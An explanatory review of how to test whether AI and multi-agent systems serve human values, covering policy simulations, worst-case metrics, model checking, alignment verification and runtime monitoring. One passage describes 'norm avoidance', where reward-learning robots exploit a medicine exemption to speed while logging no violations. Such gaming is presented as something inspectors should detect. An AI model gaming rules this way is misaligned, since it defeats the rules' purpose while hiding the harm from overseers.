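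In *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) used a baseline to study aporophobia, the philosopher Adela Cortina's term for rejection and fear of the poor. They wanted to know whether laws that discriminate against poor people also increase inequality.

They simulated 100 residents of four Barcelona districts. The program drew each agent's age, gender, income, rent, home and status (employed, unemployed, retired or homeless) from the city's open data, and charities supplied figures on people missing from the city's records. Employed agents had to go to work, and all agents had to sleep at night. From 5 p.m., each agent chose the action that would best satisfy its most urgent needs, such as food, shelter, financial security or company. A need of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 had an urgency of 0.8. To score an action, the agent multiplied each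 need's urgency by how far the action would satisfy that need and by the importance of that kind of need, then added up the results. An agent without enough money could not buy food, even if food was its most urgent need.

The researchers tested six policies that were either in force or under discussion in parliament. Legal experts from charities labelled three as discriminatory and three as not. The researchers ran ten four-month simulations of each of the 64 possible combinations, including no policies. The table shows the change in the Gini index relative to no policies, and the share of agents who ended up bankrupt, meaning in the lowest band of wealth.

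| Policies in force | Label | Gini index | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | about 0.50 | 23.8% |
| €700 a month for unemployed people | Not discriminatory | Lower | 7.9% |
| €735 a month for people with no money | Not discriminatory | About 3.5% higher | 26.6% |
| Housing for homeless people | Not discriminatory | About 3.5% higher | 27.0% |
| €500 fine for sleeping on the street or a minor crime | Discriminatory | About 3.5% higher | Not reported |
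| Prison for people who cannot pay the fine | Discriminatory | 18.3% higher | 37% |
| Eviction of people with no money | Discriminatory | 4.7% higher | Not reported |
| All three non-discriminatory policies | | 18.8% lower | 7.0% |
| All three discriminatory policies | | 20.8% higher | 39.3% |

Aguilera and colleagues conclude that discriminatory policies go together with inequality, and the last two rows support this. But two of the three non-discriminatory policies raised inequality slightly on their own, and nearly all the improvement came from unemployment benefit. The worst combination contained all three discriminatory policies plus the minimum income and the housing. Its Gini index of 0.600 was almost the same as for the discriminatory policies alone, so in this model income support and housing did not offset the punishments.

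The benefit's strength may come partly from how it is coded. By law, only people who have paid enough contributions can claim it, but the paper's simplified rule pays every unemployed agent. The housing policy also changes a homeless agent's status to unemployed, so if the program follows the printed rules, an agent who receives a home also starts to receive €700 a month.

The housing policy also shows why an inspector should assess each value separately. It failed on the Gini index, but no bankrupt agents were homeless under it, compared with 28% without any policies. A score for shelter would have recorded this success.

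The evidence for the model is thin. Its population came from real statistics, but the researchers adjusted the agents' needs by hand until their behaviour looked typical. They did not compare the results with actual inequality, evictions or homelessness in Barcelona. They assumed that agents knew and obeyed every rule and that the authorities applied the policies flawlessly. The small 3.5% increases are about 0.017 on the Gini index, close to the variation between runs that the paper reports for its best and worst combinations (0.018 and 0.020). Aguilera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Osman goes further, saying that discriminatory policies "do in fact lead to larger inequality", but the study shows this only for the simulated city.

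Some of the policies were already in force, so the city would need to know what would change if it dropped the fine and kept everything else. A comparison with no policies at all doesn't show this either.

*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) later proposed replacing wealth with a broader measure. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges a society by what people are able to do and be. A bicycle, for example, gives no mobility to somebody who can't ride one or who lives in deep snow. Under this measure, a policy that lets a homeless person see a doctor counts as an improvement even if nobody's income changes.

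### Look at the worst cases

Averages can hide serious failures. Suppose two fleets of delivery robots each cause ten near misses in ten days.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 1 every day | 0 on nine days, 10 on one day |
| Average per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with more than one | 0% | 10% |
| Average over the worst tenth of days | 1 | 10 |

An inspector who saw only the average would consider the fleets equally safe. Whether that is a mistake depends on the value being tested. If the figures were units of electricity used above a target, nine good days would make up for one bad day, but good days can't undo an injury.

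*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* applies this idea to a single agent in Craftax, a survival game. In one of three dilemmas, the agent could easily get food by killing a harmless creature, such as a cow or a snail, but the researchers counted every kill as a violation. It could farm plants instead. Without ethical training, the agent killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of episodes (plays of the game).

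The researchers compared four ways of training the agent:

- They subtracted a fixed penalty for each violation, and in some versions ended the episode after one or several violations.
- They added the game score and the ethical penalty in a weighted sum, and tried five weights.
- They adjusted the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations per episode below a limit.
- They gave the agent credit for its game score only in episodes that stayed within a budget of violations.

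The last two methods differ in when they average. If the limit is one near miss a day, Fleet B passes under the method that averages the near misses and then applies the limit. The method that applies the limit to each day and then averages gives Fleet B credit for only nine of its ten days.

The researchers first plotted each agent's average game score against its average violation rate, and the four methods were indistinguishable on this plot. They then compared three agents with similar game scores over about 2,400 episodes each.

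| Training method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent looks by far the worst, but it also violated the rule nearly twice as often on average, so the comparison doesn't only reflect how violations were spread. The agent with a limit on average violations is a fairer comparison for the agent with a budget for each episode, because the two had almost the same game score and rate of violations. The agent with the average limit exceeded one violation in about 31 episodes, against 10 for the agent with the per-episode budget, which is a real but small difference.

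In a second dilemma, about cutting too much wood, the gap was larger. The agent with a budget for each episode had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, against 55% for the agent with a limit on the average. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations, respectively. The 10% and 1.14 can't both come from the same set of episodes, because if one episode in ten had at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2. The researchers trained each agent three times and report that one run in this dilemma collapsed, so averaging over unequal runs may explain the mismatch.

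The budget for each episode requires a running count of violations, which the agent could see. The researchers also gave this count to an agent trained on the weighted sum, and its worst episodes did not improve to the same level. This is good evidence that the training objective caused the improvement, rather than the extra information. However, all the results come from one game with one agent, and the method still allows an occasional bad episode.

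The researchers in this study counted every death because the game records a kill only once per type of creature, which would have made a violent agent look restrained. An evaluation that stops at the first violation has a similar fault, because nobody can observe whether the agent would commit another.

When several agents share a setting, the inspector should look for the person treated worst as well as the worst day. Fleet A's ten near misses would be much more troubling if they all involved the same blind shopper.

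Detecting rare failures also requires many runs. If none of ten simulated runs ends in disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. After 300 runs without a disaster, the inspector can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%.

### Change who takes part

A system may pass every test only because its designers assumed a convenient population. The inspector should rerun the simulation with more rule-breakers, with agents that adapt to the rules, and with newcomers who hold different values.

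Adding rule-breakers can make the measure misleading as well as the rules less effective. In the tax society, the fairness score depends on the share of evaders who are in the poorest group, which has only 40 places. The original 10 evaders all fit, but if there are 60, at most two thirds can be in the group, so the score can't exceed 0.33 even under perfect enforcement. An inspector who saw the score fall from 0.9 to 0.3 could wrongly blame the rules.

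Scripted agents also never look for loopholes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for a learning agent that games the norms and so behaves differently from what the designer expected. Suppose the market exempts robots carrying medicine from the speed limit. A fleet that learns from rewards may discover that carrying one packet of aspirin per trip lets every robot go fast. No robot breaks a rule, so a count of violations stays at zero. To find such tricks, the inspector can train agents to earn as much as possible under the rules and then compare near misses as well as violations.

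The number of agents matters even if none of them cheats. Aguilera, Curto and colleagues (2025), in *Agents Trusting Agents?*, simulated homeless people's access to healthcare in Barcelona. People there must register as residents before they can see a family doctor, and those without an address must register through social workers, whom many distrust. The researchers compared this system with a proposed policy that drops the registration requirement. The simulation had 15 social workers and either 8 or 16 homeless agents, each of whom learned from rewards when to seek care.

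Without the policy, many more agents stayed unregistered and ended up in hospital, and public spending was higher. Doubling the number of homeless agents reduced their chances of meeting a social worker. Testing only the smaller population would have missed this shortage of social workers.

The savings call for more caution. In the model, a hospital admission costs €1,000 and a doctor's visit €30. An untreated agent's health falls by the same amount at every step until it needs admission, so early care is almost bound to be cheaper. Real data on homeless people's behaviour were scarce, so the researchers generated artificial choices from a formula, matched them to published totals, and used them to set the agents' level of trust. This checks that the fitting procedure works, but it can't show that the formula describes real people. The researchers did not test whether the results hold across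 different random starts, leaving that to future work.

Newcomers may bring different values. Tzeng and Dignum imagine agents from an individualist culture that act in their own interest and trust the system to balance the results. People in a more collectivist society may find that behaviour unacceptable even if the overall results are good. An inspector can imitate such newcomers by changing the agents' weights. If language models play the newcomers, the inspector should first check that they express the values assigned to them. In the study by Atif and colleagues, most of the agents did not.

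The inspector should make each change larger until the system fails. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated community, survival fell abruptly once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, and a test with one agent in ten would have missed the drop. But no inspector can try every population. McKinlay and colleagues mention Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for this problem, "unforeseen instantiation", which means that people can't anticipate every situation an autonomous agent will meet.

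### Prove what is small enough to prove

Simulations sample what a system might do. In model checking, a program explores every possible execution of a model of the system, usually a simplified one, and checks whether a precisely stated property holds in each.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish two kinds of property worth proving. One is that a program applies its ethical rules correctly, and the other is that those rules produce the right action in chosen scenarios.

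Their example of correct application is a robot that can step in when a person walks towards danger. A planner suggests tasks, a simulator predicts their results, and a separate component called a governor ranks the tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws: protect people, then obey orders, then protect yourself. For every pair of tasks, the researchers let each law favour one, the other or neither. Three tasks and three laws give nine comparisons and up to 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. The model checker checked them and confirmed, for instance, that the governor chose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second.

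This proof covers only the governor's choice between tasks that already have rankings. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the person will turn left, the governor will choose the wrong task even though it follows the rankings correctly. Dennis and Fisher also say the proof doesn't show whether Asimov's laws match anyone's values.

The second kind of property concerns scenarios. Dennis and Fisher describe a pilotless aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its principles are to avoid harming people, animals, itself and property, in that order of importance. The possible landing sites are a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field, but some may be unavailable. The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would use the road only if there was no empty field.

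The printed example also shows that such a proof can leave a choice open. Landing on the road and landing among the power lines both violate only the principle about property, so the principles alone give no reason to prefer either site, even though a pilot might strongly prefer one.

Checking scenarios can expose a mistake that everybody has approved. Dennis and Fisher programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The home could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and lit lamps a value of -1, because lamps use electricity.

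Suppose there is a fire at night, and people can see to leave only if the lights are on. The total is 10 - 1 = 9, which is clearly good. But the lit lamps count as a bad consequence and are the means by which people get out, so the principle forbids the evacuation and the home does nothing.

The designers had not foreseen this, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people reading the same model would have approved it. They therefore reject the idea that a system is correct because stakeholders approved its values. Checking that the home always evacuates during a fire, by day or night, exposes the problem. The original team couldn't agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lamps would then be neutral, and the electricity use would be a side effect instead of a means of escape.

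Proofs become harder as systems grow. If each of ten robots can be in 100 places, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ arrangements to consider. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* warns that full verification is probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems, and that learning procedures are especially hard to verify. Designers often verify one part and make assumptions about the rest. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Ethan, a system that reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances. The model checker confirmed that Ethan broke a principle only when all other options were worse, but its designers assumed that testing or verification had already made its normal operation ethical. Verifying several agents at once is less common. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites a method by Ghosh and Smith that covers multi-agent settings and changing environments, with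 a drone as the case study.

When the inspector can't see inside an agent, a few well-chosen questions may replace a full proof. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest "driver's test" that would show whether an agent shares a person's values. Suppose the council wants every market robot to give safety between 50% and 60% of the weight. Two questions are enough to check this. A robot that gives up 0.3 of freedom for 0.3 of safety must weigh safety above 50%. If it also refuses to give up 0.3 of freedom for 0.2 of safety, it must weigh safety below 60%.

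Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. In the market example, the result applies only if the robot adds up weighted scores, uses the council's groundings, and chooses the same way in the market as in the test. A language-model agent may meet none of these conditions.

### Try it with people

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of field tests. None of the methods for choosing rules, designing rewards or building agents that reason about values appears to have a published trial in which people lived or worked with the finished system while researchers measured whether it served their values. Researchers tested the tax rules, the donation boxes and the homelessness policies only in simulation. Some studies did involve people, such as the students who said with whom they would share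 their location, but these participants supplied preferences and never used the system. McKinlay and colleagues call for more studies with human participants.

Some work is closer to practical use. Osman describes the advice system for doctors at Hospital del Mar as work in progress, along with training simulations that would help new firefighters adopt their department's values.

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how aligned an AI system seems to the people watching it. The researchers tested it on 673 people in the United States and Britain, 601 of whom gave usable answers. Participants judged scenes with a self-driving car, a household robot, a photo editor, a travel assistant, a chatbot that voiced harmful ideas, and a care robot that enforced its buyer's health goals against the user's will. They saw videos or pictures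 of conversations and did not use the systems themselves. The questionnaire would be useful in a trial, but it measures people's impressions, so a polite robot may seem well aligned to someone who never learns that it blocked an ambulance.

The market's council could run a modest field test for three months, with the robots at slow speed in some weeks and medium speed in others, in random order. It would count near misses and blocked walkers, and interview shoppers, porters and people who have stopped coming. This would show whether the simulated effects appear in the real building. It wouldn't show what happens over several years, which Tzeng and Dignum think validation may require.

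### Keep checking while the system runs

A system that passed its tests can later become misaligned even if it stays the same, because people's values and circumstances change. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of growing concern about the environment, which may lead people to want sustainability to have more weight than the designers gave it.

In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose treating ethical preferences as requirements that a system monitors and revises while it runs. They use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits that law and safety impose, and soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. For example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but how close it may fly to houses or nests is a matter of soft ethics and can change with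 the season, the place and local opinion. Designers would therefore specify how the drone learns about preferences, detects conflicts and updates its behaviour, instead of fixing one trade-off in advance.

Deciding when to revise a system is hard. Autili and colleagues point out that ethical requirements are often vague or disputed, so there may be no clear point at which a system stops meeting them. Some conflicts appear only in use, for instance when a village holds a festival under the drone's usual route.

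An operator can still agree on some triggers in advance. Suppose the market has 1,000 crossings a day and normally 5 near misses per 100 crossings, or 50 a day. If near misses occur independently, the count will exceed 64 by chance on about one day in forty. The operator could therefore investigate after a single day above 64 and intervene after several such days in one week.

| What the council observes | Response |
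|---|---|
| A robot injures somebody or breaks the law | Stop the robots involved immediately |
| Several days in a week with more than 64 near misses | Lower the speed limit while looking for the cause |
| Fewer frail visitors than in the same month last year | Ask those who stopped coming |
| Shoppers disagree with the safety score more often than at launch | Rewrite the grounding |
| A new type of robot arrives | Repeat the simulations and proofs |

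Not every departure from a value should trigger a revision. Tzeng and Dignum describe someone who drives to work in bad weather and makes up for it by leaving the car at home on a weekend trip. The operator can judge sustainability over a whole month, but a single injury is enough to trigger a revision, for the same reason that harm should not be averaged over episodes. Tzeng and Dignum acknowledge that it is unclear when a temporary departure has become permanent.

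Software could take over some of this work. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) analyses ways of changing norms while a multiagent system is running, and looks ahead to a program that monitors the system and suggests or makes revisions. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' priorities could keep rerunning its checks on standard scenarios and warn somebody if the new priorities produce an unacceptable result. The smart home, for instance, would check whether it still evacuates people during a fire.

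Automatic revision can be manipulated. A delivery company could send the market many complaints about slow robots, and a program that follows feedback would raise the speed limit. Autili and colleagues list this among their open questions. They also want a record of every adaptation and the preferences, constraints and circumstances that led to it, so that an auditor could, for example, trace a change in the speed limit to a hundred complaints from one address. Their paper proposes a research agenda and doesn't build or test such a system. For groups of language-model agents, Pesare and colleagues likewise leave to future work the problem of shifting values and ways of measuring whether a system preserves those values.

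### Whose definition is it?

Critics can object that this scoring is circular. The designer decides what fairness means, a program searches for rules that score well on that definition, and the high score then serves as evidence that the system is fair. A fairness score of 0.93 in the tax society shows that the search worked, but it can't show that fairness requires keeping tax evaders poor.

Asking stakeholders to approve the definition is a weak test, because people can approve a model without seeing what follows from it, as the smart home example shows. Asking them to judge new cases is a better test. People who accept a formula may still reject its result for a particular afternoon in the market, and their judgement doesn't come from the designer.

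The inspector can also score the results with another formula. Instead of the Gini index, for example, they could use the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40%. Suppose ten people share €200. Under one tax, four of them end up with €10 each, five with €20 each and one with €60. Under another, eight end up with €11 each, one with €54 and one with €58. The first tax is more equal by the Gini index (0.30 against 0.36) but less equal by the Palma ratio (1.5 against 1.3). If a system scores well on only one formula, its designer has to explain why that formula fits the case.

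The 2024 Barcelona simulation avoids this circularity in a different way. Lawyers from charities decided which policies were discriminatory, and the researchers measured the distribution of wealth. The results could therefore have contradicted the lawyers' labels, which makes the test more informative than one that could only confirm them. The results did partly contradict the labels for minimum income and housing.

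None of these answers settles whose judgement counts. If most residents of a city dislike seeing people sleep on the street, their verdicts on new cases may well support the €500 fine. Aguilera and colleagues suggest using questionnaires to ask homeless people about their priorities. An inspector could then report their answers separately from everybody else's. The council would still have to choose between the two sets of answers, but it could no longer present the majority's view as the view of the people affected.
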